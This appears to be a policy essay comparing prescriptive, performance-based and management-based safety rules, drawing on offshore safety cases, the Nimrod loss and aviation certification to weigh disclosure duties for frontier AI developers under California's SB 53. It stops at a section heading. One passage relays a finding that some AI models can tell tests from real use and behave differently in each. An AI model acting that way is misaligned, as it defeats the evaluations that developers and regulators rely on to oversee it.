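# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Regulation: Lessons for AI Disclosure Rules

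## What a safety rule can command, and where disclosure fits

Prescriptive and performance-based regulation are two of the main ways governments try to make dangerous industries safer. A prescriptive rule requires a specific action, technology or design, such as building a pipeline from a given grade of steel. A performance-based rule requires a measurable result, such as keeping a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level, and lets the firm choose the method. Regulators also widely use a third type, the management-based rule, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks and to plan, carry out and document controls. Regulators of offshore oil, aviation and pollution have used all three types for decades, and governments now face the same choices over artificial intelligence.

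Reporting is one of the first areas of AI where the choice has come up. SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer usually uses several mitigations, which are measures that reduce a risk from the model. For example, the developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen its output before the user sees it. To check whether mitigations work, developers run model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might give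 the model several hundred requests for help with a weapon and count how many it refuses.

Lawmakers have to decide what a developer must write down about a risk and its mitigation. They could require only a statement that the developer has dealt with the risk, or they could require evidence of what the mitigation achieves or a description of how the developer built it. These requirements burden developers to different degrees and fail in different ways. To compare them, it helps to know first what kinds of command a safety rule can contain.

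### Four kinds of command

The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, to compare prescriptive with performance-based rules. The study committee decided that the two labels were part of the problem, because people used them inconsistently and because "prescriptive" had become faintly insulting while "performance-based" sounded modern. In its 2018 report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the committee sorted rules with a grid instead.

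*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter by the National Academies committee, explains the two distinctions that form the grid. The first is whether a rule requires a means (an action the firm must take) or an end (a result the firm must reach or avoid). The second is whether the rule targets one contributor to the harm, which the committee calls the micro level, or the harm as a whole, which it calls the macro level. The examples below are the committee's.

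| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve (prescriptive rule) | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels (performance-based rule) |
| Macro | Establish and carry out a safety management programme (management-based rule) | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (general duty, or liability after the event) |

American car regulation illustrates the difference between micro and macro rules. The agency in charge has issued hundreds of safety standards, each a micro rule for one factor in crash safety, such as lighting, braking, stability or the protection of people in the car. For fuel economy, the same agency uses a macro rule. It sets an average for each manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet it, without regulating the weight of the car or the size of the engine.

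The bottom right-hand cell hardly looks like regulation, since a firm under a general duty gets no instructions in advance but pays if something goes wrong. That can be a strong incentive, but the committee lists reasons not to rely on it alone where accidents are catastrophic. Managers may not believe the accident will happen, or may expect to have left by the time it does. Insurance and bankruptcy limit what the firm can lose, and the law may cap liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills.

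Rules within the same cell still differ a great deal. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation who later sat on the Academies committee, had encountered this when summarizing a workshop of regulators and academics. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) compares two rules for controlling plants beside a railway track. One says that vegetation must not become a fire hazard or block the view, and the other says that it must stay at least three feet away. Both command a result, but the railway and the inspector can argue about what counts as a fire hazard, whereas they can check the distance with a tape measure. Some firms dislike loosely worded results because they give discretion to the inspector as well as to the firm.

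Much of AI safety reporting resembles management-based regulation. American meat and poultry plants work under a rule of this kind, called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). As Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe it in *Management-Based Regulation*, the plant must list what could contaminate the food at every stage of processing and find the points where it can control each hazard. It must then set a limit for each point, check that it stays within the limit, and write down what it will do if it doesn't. The Department of Agriculture can inspect the plan and all the records, but the plant chooses the control points and the limits.

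The National Academies committee considers it a plain mistake to call management-based rules performance-based, though people often do because these rules leave so much to the firm. Safety cases are a prominent example. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain requires one from the operators of offshore oil and gas installations. The rule resembles a performance standard because operators have wide freedom over equipment and procedures. But the law requires them to do the analysis, make the argument and run the platform accordingly, without setting an accident rate that the platform must stay under. An operator with no safety case is in breach even if it never has an accident. The committee therefore puts safety cases in the macro-means cell with other management-based rules. Such rules are in one sense quite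 prescriptive, since a firm may not substitute some other activity for the planning. The label matters because people who hear that a regime is performance-based may assume that someone has measured how safely firms operate.

British officials tend instead to distinguish mainly between rules, under which the regulator decides in advance what safety demands, and goals, under which the firm works it out as it acts. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), finished in 2015, surveyed the literature on both for the UK government. Decker's standard illustration is motorway driving. A rules-based regulator sets a limit of 70 miles per hour, and the police need only check whether a driver exceeded it. A goals-based regulator tells drivers to go no faster than is prudent, so each driver has to judge what is prudent on a wet night, and a police officer has to judge it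 again afterwards.

Decker's "goals" include both precise performance targets and broad principles. He treats management-based regulation as separate because it regulates a process rather than an outcome. Yet one of his main British examples of goals-based regulation is health and safety law, which includes the offshore safety case. That system is usually called a goal-setting regime, meaning that it sets broad safety duties and each firm must show it has met them. In the committee's terms, it is largely management-based, because under it firms assess, plan and document.

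Decker's findings favour neither prescriptive nor performance-based regulation. Most regulators combine the two, setting goals with detailed guidance or rules with exceptions. Each approach has been linked to a disaster. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant concluded that regulation had turned operators into "rule-following automatons". Critics of the flexible standards in New Zealand's building code blame them in part for some 42,000 leaking homes and a bill of $11.3 billion. Decker also reports that small firms often struggle with goals, with some doing too little, others doing far too much, and consultants profiting from both.

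### When each kind suits

Coglianese and Lazer offer the most useful test for choosing among the three main types of rule. They argue that if regulators could learn everything without effort, any type would work equally well. A regulator with perfect knowledge could, for example, list exactly the right equipment for every plant in the country and keep the list current. Real regulators have to spend time and money gathering information, so the best type of rule is the one that relies on information they can get easily.

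The choice of rule depends on whether the government can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at a bearable cost, and on whether the firms are alike. Coglianese and Lazer consider firms alike when they operate in similar ways at any given time and their technology stays fairly stable. If firms are alike and the regulator knows a method that works, it can prescribe that method. If it can measure results, it can set a performance limit, which will generally cost less than prescribing equipment because each firm finds its own cheapest way to comply. If neither condition holds, a management-based rule is best justified, because the firm knows its own hazards better than any inspector could.

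They caution that in the last case the firm has the knowledge but may not have a motive to use it for the public's benefit, and some firms will write the cheapest plan that passes. A management-based rule therefore works only if the regulator can tell a serious plan from one written only to pass, and can check that the firm follows it. The regulator no longer has to measure the harm but must judge the quality of the firm's management, which may be no easier.

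The National Academies committee describes three pipeline hazards, and the test gives a different result for each. The first is corrosion of buried steel. Engineers understand it well, and the standard remedy, a low-voltage current through the pipe, works for practically every operator, so the regulator can simply prescribe it. Pipes also split when the pressure inside is too high. The safe level depends on the steel, the thickness of the wall and how the manufacturer made the pipe, but pressure is easy to measure, so the regulator supplies a formula for the maximum and lets designers choose the rest.

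The third hazard is a farmer or a building crew digging into the line. How likely that is, and how many people it would hurt, depends on what lies above each stretch of pipe. The regulator prescribes one proven measure, a telephone service that people can call before they dig. Beyond that, it requires each operator to write its own damage prevention programme, which may mean patrols in one place and protective casing in another. So the test applies to each hazard rather than to a whole industry, and sensible rules for a single pipe can include all three types of rule.

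AI developers seem at present to be suited mostly to management-based rules. Few developers work at the frontier, and their models may resemble one another more than oil platforms do, but their methods change too fast to count as stable. Results are also hard to measure. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) relays an international scientific review's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Developers have begun writing what amount to management plans. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks describing the tests and mitigations they intend to apply as their models grow more capable. A prescriptive or performance-based rule could still suit a particular AI hazard that turns out to be well understood or easy to measure.

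### Where disclosure fits

The National Academies committee argues that a duty to disclose belongs in different cells of the grid depending on its purpose. If the aim is to inform consumers, the duty is a micro-means rule, such as a requirement to print a particular label. If the aim is to make the firm notice its own contribution to a larger problem and act on it, the duty is a macro-means rule, related to the safety management programme. Coglianese and Lazer made much the same distinction in 2003. They call the second kind of disclosure an elementary form of management-based regulation, since the firm has to gather facts but not plan around them. The committee adds that disclosure can also help the regulator enforce other rules and push firms to comply for fear of bad publicity.

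The aim of a disclosure affects what it needs to contain. A report for outsiders has to include enough information for them to judge by. A report meant to make managers think could in principle work even if nobody else read it. Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals comes close to this. It requires large users to draw up plans for using less, but they don't have to follow the plans, and the public can't see them.

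California's legislature appears to want both effects. In *California SB 53* (2025), it declares an intent "to create more transparency" and adds in the same sentence that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. A form of disclosure that serves one of these aims well might do little for the other.

A legislature can decide what AI developers must do separately from what they must disclose, though people who argue about disclosure often confuse the two choices. A law can require developers to describe their method without mandating any particular one. Under such a law, a developer could filter its training data, screen the model's outputs instead, or use a new method, as long as it explained what it did. A law could also prescribe a technique in detail and require only a ticked box as proof. The objection that lawmakers should not tell engineers how to build safe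 models applies to prescriptive rules, but it is not by itself a reason against making engineers explain how they built theirs.

In practice the separation can weaken. Regulators often publish a means of compliance, a method they accept as one way, though not necessarily the only way, to satisfy a broader requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for HACCP plans, and its guidance lets processors use other controls if they can show that these protect the consumer equally well. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding anyway, because following it is safer. Published descriptions of AI mitigations could have a similar effect if regulators or customers began to regard one company's method as the normal one. That would be a stronger reason to use the descriptions carefully than to avoid collecting them.

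We can now name the three kinds of disclosure. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for help making nerve agents.

- A bare statement says only that the developer assessed a risk and addressed it. Here it might be one sentence: the company considered chemical weapons and put appropriate safeguards in place.
- A results disclosure gives what the mitigation achieves, with the tests and scores that show it: how many requests the testers tried, how they disguised them, how often the model refused.
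- A method disclosure gives how the developer built the mitigation, including the data, training or process it used: where the example requests came from, who or what judged the answers, at what stage the training took place.

A disclosure rule affects safety only if somebody reacts to the disclosure, such as a manager who is embarrassed by the draft, a regulator who follows it up or a customer who goes elsewhere. Requiring developers to disclose their results or methods therefore differs from setting a performance standard or prescribing a method. A developer that publishes a very poor score has complied fully with a duty to disclose results, whereas a factory that publishes emissions above its limit is still over the limit.

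### How the rules fail, and how much anyone knows about it

Three failures recur in the history of safety regulation. Box-ticking means producing a required document or completing a required step without doing the safety work it should reflect. Gaming means meeting the measured requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. Ossification means that rules, or the methods firms use, stay the same after better ones become available.

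The National Academies committee links each type of rule most closely with one problem. Prescriptive rules go out of date. Performance-based rules encourage firms to focus on passing the test. Management-based rules lead to thick files on a management system that have little to do with what happens on the platform, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping". These links are loose, though. Decker finds both the tick-box mentality and the hunt for loopholes under detailed prescriptive rules, where a firm can say that it did everything on the list. The committee itself cites a study of small American firms that gamed a management-based rule on hazardous chemicals by moving some of their stock off-site to get below the quantity at which the rule applied. Some of that stock ended up in less safe storage than before.

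Rules ossify because they take a long time to change. Decker quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's figures from the 1990s for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which took more than a year and a half to prepare a rule, half a year to collect public comments, and a further sixteen months to analyse the comments and issue the rule. That is well over three years for one rule. A law that named a particular AI mitigation would have to stay useful through at least that kind of delay.

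Nobody can say with much confidence how common these failures are, or whether one type of rule suffers less from them than another. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for studies that systematically compared performance standards with other types of regulation by searching the academic literature, asking the regulators and researchers at their workshop, and querying an international mailing list of specialists. They found none. Decker's survey, twelve years later, still reports only limited empirical work. In *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of its 2018 report, the National Academies committee also concluded that claims about the merits of each type are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. The committee therefore labels the advantages and disadvantages it lists as "claimed".

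Some of this may never be known. The disasters that matter most are rare, so a decade without one proves little about whether the rule in force works. Firms also usually have some safety practices before a rule takes effect. When the United States began to require safety management systems offshore, many drilling contractors already ran similar systems because other countries had required them, and the committee saw no easy way to tell what the American rule had added.

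## Offshore safety cases: the operator argues that its platform is safe

On 6 July 1988, condensate, a very flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked and caught fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The explosions and fires killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Until then, Britain had regulated its platforms mainly with prescriptive rules. Afterwards it built its offshore law around the safety case, in which a firm must explain in writing why its operations are safe. Britain has kept that system for more than thirty years, so there is an unusually long record of its effects.

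### Why Britain gave up on detailed rules

*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, traces the early offshore rules to licence conditions modelled on the onshore drilling regime of the 1930s. Parliament passed an offshore safety act only in 1971, six years after the Sea Gem, Britain's first offshore rig, collapsed and killed thirteen workers. The government then changed its approach on land with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which gave employers a general duty to keep people safe so far as reasonably practicable and led to a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). But in 1980 a government committee advised leaving offshore safety with the Department of Energy, which continued to use detailed rules.

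Those rules gave oil companies little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms, because they could comply by doing what the regulations listed. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* reports a later speech in which Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, described the consequences. The operator had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited deluge system, and the first explosion wrecked both. The operator had never systematically identified and assessed what could go wrong. Cullen called this "a dangerously superficial approach".

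Government inspectors had missed it too, though they visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen found a striking contrast between their findings and the evidence at his inquiry. The inspectors checked a sample of the platform's equipment, from which they could learn little about whether the equipment would survive an explosion.

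Cullen published his report on 12 November 1990. It made 106 recommendations, by Barrell's (1992) count. The most important were to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE and to make every operator submit a safety case. The energy minister told Parliament that the government had immediately accepted the report's conclusions and recommendations (Hansard 1991). The industry offered little resistance. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reported that the operators' association had itself proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. The association also expected its members to have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, two years before the government made the new regulations.

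### From a list of hazards to an accepted case

The Safety Case Regulations took effect in May 1993 and gave operators until 30 November 1995 to get their cases accepted. Every installation needs its own case. Suppose a company runs a production platform with a module full of gas compressors. Its engineers begin by making a long list of accidents that could kill several people at once, such as a gas leak that explodes in the compressor module, a well that blows out or a ship that hits the platform.

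The engineers then estimate how likely and how deadly each accident is, usually with quantitative risk assessment, which combines data on past failures with models of how fires and explosions spread. One common output is the potential loss of life, the average number of deaths expected on the platform each year. To calculate it, they multiply each accident's yearly frequency by the number of people it would kill, then add up the results. If a compressor leak would cause an explosion about once in a thousand years and kill ten people, it adds 0.01 deaths a year to the total.

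Next, the company sets out its controls. For the compressor leak, these might be gas detectors, valves that cut off the supply, and a blast wall between the module and the living quarters. Controls also include procedures. On Piper Alpha, the condensate escaped after workers restarted a pump that had been under maintenance, so the company has to explain how one shift finds out what another has taken apart. It must also describe its management system, including who is responsible for each task and how the company audits itself.

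The company must then show that it has reduced the risks to "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British courts have long held that a firm must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose a stronger blast wall would halve the deaths expected from the compressor leak, saving 0.1 lives on average over twenty years. If the company values a life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a wall that cost £400,000, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The company could refuse a £20 million redesign that achieved the same thing. The law sets no exact ratio, so this is one of the points operators and regulators argue about.

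The company submits the finished case to HSE, whose specialists look for weaknesses. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first two years of these reviews. When informal discussion did not settle a concern, HSE sent the company an "issue note" graded by severity. By the end of March 1995 it had sent 13 notes at the top level, meaning it would not accept the case until the company resolved the problem, and 575 at the next level, meaning it might not. In a limited sample, almost 45 per cent of notes concerned engineering, 40 per cent concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the rest concerned management. As a result, some companies installed new equipment, and others improved the fire protection on escape routes or redid their hazard analysis.

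An operator may not run the platform until HSE has accepted its safety case. Acceptance does not transfer responsibility to HSE, but many workers misunderstood HSE's role. In a survey for the same evaluation, more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases.

The operator must also arrange for independent and competent people to examine the platform's safety-critical elements throughout the platform's life. These are the parts whose failure could cause a major accident and the parts meant to limit one. If the safety case depends on a valve closing within a certain time, someone other than the valve's owner has to check that it is suitable and still works. Debates about safety cases tend to focus on the document, so this check is easy to overlook.

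Finally, the operator has to keep the case current. The 1992 regulations required a fresh submission every three years. New regulations in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years, though a material change to the platform still needs HSE's acceptance first. One aim was to let HSE staff read fewer safety cases and do more inspection and verification. The current regulations, from 2015, implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. They require operators to consider the major environmental damage an accident could cause as well as the deaths. They also require a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, which many operators regard as the main drawback of the change. Some engineers complain that safety cases have become too unwieldy for anyone except regulators and safety specialists to use.

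### The detailed rules underneath

Some specific requirements remained alongside the safety case. Wilkinson, who helped develop the regime at HSE in the 1990s, stresses in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that Cullen recommended both prescriptive and goal-setting rules and that Britain adopted both. Mansfield (1992) likewise expected goal-setting regulations to "supplement" the older prescriptive style.

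The clearest example of a prescriptive rule that remains is a 1989 requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to platforms. On Piper Alpha, gas from pipelines to neighbouring platforms had fed the fire. The valves were a known remedy and suited practically every platform, so the government required them without waiting for Cullen's report. The requirement is now in pipeline regulations from 1996. Other rules require each installation to have a manager in charge and require operators to consult elected safety representatives.

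Regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response followed in 1995. They mostly set goals, and HSE expected some provisions to save companies money by removing older requirements. They came with an Approved Code of Practice, though. A company may depart from the code, but if HSE prosecutes it, the company has to prove that it met the law in some other way. Managers told HSE's researchers that they feared a drift back to prescription, and most were referring to these regulations rather than the safety case itself. One said the additional rules threatened to dilute the power of the safety case.

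So operators have always had to meet a minimum set of specific duties, even though they are free to argue their own case. Crediting or blaming the safety case alone for how British platforms have performed since 1993 would be misleading.

### What the accident data can and cannot show

HSE's 1995 evaluation drew on interviews with 78 managers at 25 companies, 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers, a survey of costs and two internal studies. Managers broadly supported the regime. They said it had made them think about risk more systematically and spend safety money where it would do most good. Among the workers, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. Compliance had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

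These are opinions, and HSE was evaluating its own regime, although it hired Aberdeen University to run the surveys. The managers' answers also show how difficult it is to isolate the effect of the regulations. Nine of the 21 operators and rig owners said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten mainly credited Cullen's report. Companies probably made some of their changes before 1993 in anticipation of the regulations, so even a careful manager might struggle to separate the effect of the regulations from that of the report.

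HSE also tried to estimate the effect on risk. In 13 safety cases that contained enough figures, it compared the potential loss of life before and after the improvements each company had planned. The total fell from 4 expected deaths a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70 per cent, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. The companies had calculated these figures themselves, in documents meant to persuade HSE, and some of the work was still to come. HSE acknowledged that other laws, new technology and commercial pressures had probably contributed. The study therefore shows that operators found large risks and planned to reduce them, but not how many lives the regime saved.

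In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the regime for HSE. As Wilkinson quotes it, Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits and disadvantages, so this is again mostly evidence about what people in the industry thought.

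Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp used accident data instead. They studied hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas from a platform's equipment. A leak of this kind started the Piper Alpha fire, and leaks are common enough to count: operators in British waters had 4,294 between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major. For the years 1995 to 2011, the researchers sorted installations into groups by type, location, water depth and age, and fitted this model to the number of releases in each group each year:

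ln(expected releases) = constant + b × year + effects of type, location, depth and age + ln(number of installations)

The last term adjusts for the number of installations, since a group with more of them will have more leaks. The number of interest, b, is the trend that remains after adjusting for the other factors. Their basic model assumes that leaks follow a Poisson distribution, and it gave a fall of 3.2 per cent a year. The counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, so they also tried a negative binomial model, which gave 3.6 per cent. Compounded from 1995 to 2011, either rate means roughly 40 per cent fewer leaks.

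The trend is fragile. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price, the estimated decline became 0.8 per cent a year in one model and 5.1 per cent in the other, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Oil became much more expensive over the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of price. Their year-by-year estimates raise another doubt, because releases stayed close to their 1995 level until 2004 and nearly all the fall came afterwards, more than a decade after the regulations took effect. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the decline in the raw counts and may be an artefact.

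Even a steady decline would not prove that safety cases caused it. The data begin after the reform, so they cannot be used to compare leaks before and after, and the model includes no measure of regulation. The researchers treat the trend as a sign of the regime's effect, but it also reflects better equipment, changes in how reliably companies report leaks and anything else that shifted gradually over those years. They had no figures for what operators spent on maintenance or how HSE targeted its inspections. Their conclusion that the decline reflects the efforts of companies and the regulator is plausible, but their method cannot distinguish it from several other explanations.

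A stronger study would compare Britain with an oil-producing country that kept its old rules, over a period that included years before 1993. If leaks fell faster in Britain, safety cases would be more likely to be the cause. But the study would understate their effect if companies took British practice to the comparison country, because leaks would fall there too. In HSE's survey, 15 of the 16 oil companies said that the British regulations had improved their operations abroad.

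### How a safety case turns into paperwork

The best-documented failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had allowed fuel to reach the duct for decades.

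The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's project team completed it in 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished, and deliberately did not reveal how much remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.

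The file itself recorded H73 as unresolved. A reader who checked the open hazards in the reports would have had a good chance of finding the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave thought that few people looked because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying must be safe. Because they had already settled on the conclusion, writing the case became a box-ticking exercise.

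In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults that he had found in military safety cases generally. The ministry routinely paid consultants to write safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen, and a long report helped to justify their fees. At the Nimrod's home base, few of the people who flew and maintained it knew that a safety case existed. Trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones, and cases for old aircraft described the original design instead of the aircraft's current condition. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was good.

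Cullen had heard similar complaints about railways when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. Another railway official described the use of outside consultants to write safety cases as completely ineffective. These complaints span two industries and different regulators, so the Nimrod case was probably not just the product of one incompetent team. But inquiries can't show how common such failures are, because they follow disasters and don't examine the safety cases that worked.

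One trap that Haddon-Cave takes from the safety engineer Tim Kelly is especially relevant to disclosure. A company may state in its safety case that it has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to a log for the details, when the entries in the log are less clear-cut. The length of the safety case makes this bare statement look better supported than it is, and only a reader who checks the log will notice.

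A safety case need not contain everything. In the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, Cullen worried about bureaucratic safety cases and thought it enough for the document to list the methods used and where to find the details. Haddon-Cave also wanted short documents. He recommended that the ministry write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority. He did not recommend abolishing safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable" when people used them properly.

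Haddon-Cave had given the oil industry a similar warning in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech at a conference marking 25 years since Piper Alpha. He spoke of a "false comfort" in compliance, where people attend to the process and lose sight of the problem. Oil companies had once found that comfort in prescriptive rules, and he argued that a safety case could provide it just as well.

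### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes deeper than careless writing. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which circulated from 2011, is probably the best-known critique of the method. Her central criticism, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) places alongside Haddon-Cave's findings, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen. An engineer asked to show that a platform is safe will collect tests that it passed, while one asked to find out how it might kill people will look elsewhere and may find a hazard such as a hot duct beside a fuel tank.

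Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He was right to ask for evidence, but the statistics he pointed to began only in the late 1990s, so they could not be used to measure the reform's effect. A comparison between industries would prove little anyway, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and a higher accident rate might be due to the work rather than the regulation.

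Wilkinson largely accepts the criticism about confirmation bias. He argues that the regulator is the remedy, and says this is why Britain and Australia insist that officials with the necessary skill and standing rigorously challenge the safety case. He also notes that prescriptive rules themselves assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. He considers the Nimrod a poor test of the method because its safety case was so badly flawed.

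His reply is partly persuasive. The Nimrod project had no outside regulator with the power to ground the aircraft until somebody dealt with the open hazards, whereas HSE could stop an operator from running its platform. The 588 serious issue notes from the first two years show that HSE staff read the cases and found fault with them. But the remedy depends on how well officials apply it. The inspectors who visited Piper Alpha were also outsiders, and they missed what Cullen later found. A regulator that depends on the company for its information may also miss what the company misses, especially if it sees only the evidence that the company chose to include.

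Leveson's preferred comparison was the American nuclear submarine programme, which relies on strict and detailed requirements. Wilkinson objected that one navy runs those submarines, in only a few designs, while many companies run offshore installations that differ widely even within a type. This objection is consistent with Coglianese and Lazer's view that prescription suits firms that are alike. The two sides may disagree less on this point than they seem to, since each describes an approach that suits the industry they have in mind.

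Neither side can settle the argument with data. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases make systems safer than spending the same money on other safety work would, and found very little. The most thorough review relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects amounted to "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they have no obvious reason to play down the evidence in its favour.

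Habli and colleagues also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Few safety cases are public, companies do not share data, and no company will pay to develop the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. They suggest studying how safety cases change what people do, for example whether writing one leads engineers to understand their system better. They want researchers to test that idea against less favorable ones, including the possibility that the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. This seems sensible, and it would at least help to separate the value of writing a safety case from the value of having somebody challenge it.

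### The American alternative

Before 2010, the United States regulated offshore drilling roughly as Britain had before Piper Alpha. The federal regulator wrote detailed rules for equipment, and its inspectors checked rigs against a list of possible violations. The industry had published a recommended practice for safety management in 1993, but companies did not have to follow it. On 20 April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

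Later that year the Interior Department made safety management programmes compulsory. In 2013 it gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required companies to use accredited outside auditors. It also kept detailed rules, and in 2016 it issued new requirements for controlling wells, including rules on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It relaxed some of these requirements in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023.

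Both countries therefore combine management-based rules with prescriptive ones, but they check the management part differently. An American operator has auditors examine its safety management programme, normally every three years, and sends the regulator their report. It does not need the regulator to accept the programme before work begins, and it has no general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. In Britain, HSE receives the operator's own argument that the risks are low enough, and can refuse to accept it. The American system gives the regulator less to read, but it relies heavily on auditors, and both Cullen and Haddon-Cave faulted auditors in Britain for following the paperwork instead of the work.

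## Aviation certification: evidence about the process when tests cannot settle the matter

Regulators of oil platforms can count leaks, but the worst failures of an airliner's computers are so rare that a manufacturer could test its software for decades without learning whether it is safe enough. Aviation regulators still set a numerical limit on how often these failures may happen. For software, they accept evidence about how the manufacturer built it instead of proof that it meets the limit. This makes aviation a close parallel to a rule requiring AI developers to disclose their methods.

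### One failure in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of each new type of American airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how often each kind of failure may happen. Catastrophic failures, which would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects one to happen to any aircraft of that type over the type's entire service life, a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

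The FAA treats the numerical safety target as an aid to judgment. A calculation that meets the target is some evidence of safety but may not be enough. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation for the figure. Suppose an airliner type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. For theqhole fleet to complete its service life without one, the manufacturer has to keep the rate of each to about one in a billion hours. Many fleets are now much larger. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note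 that with 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at this rate has roughly a one in ten chance of happening at least once, so the target is not extravagant.

For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can often reach the required reliability by using backups. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The manufacturer can test each pump for a manageable time and multiply the failure rates. This doesn't work for software, because it fails from design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. If a certain combination of speed and altitude makes one computer give a wrong answer, an identical backup will give the same wrong answer at the same moment.

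### Why nobody can test for it

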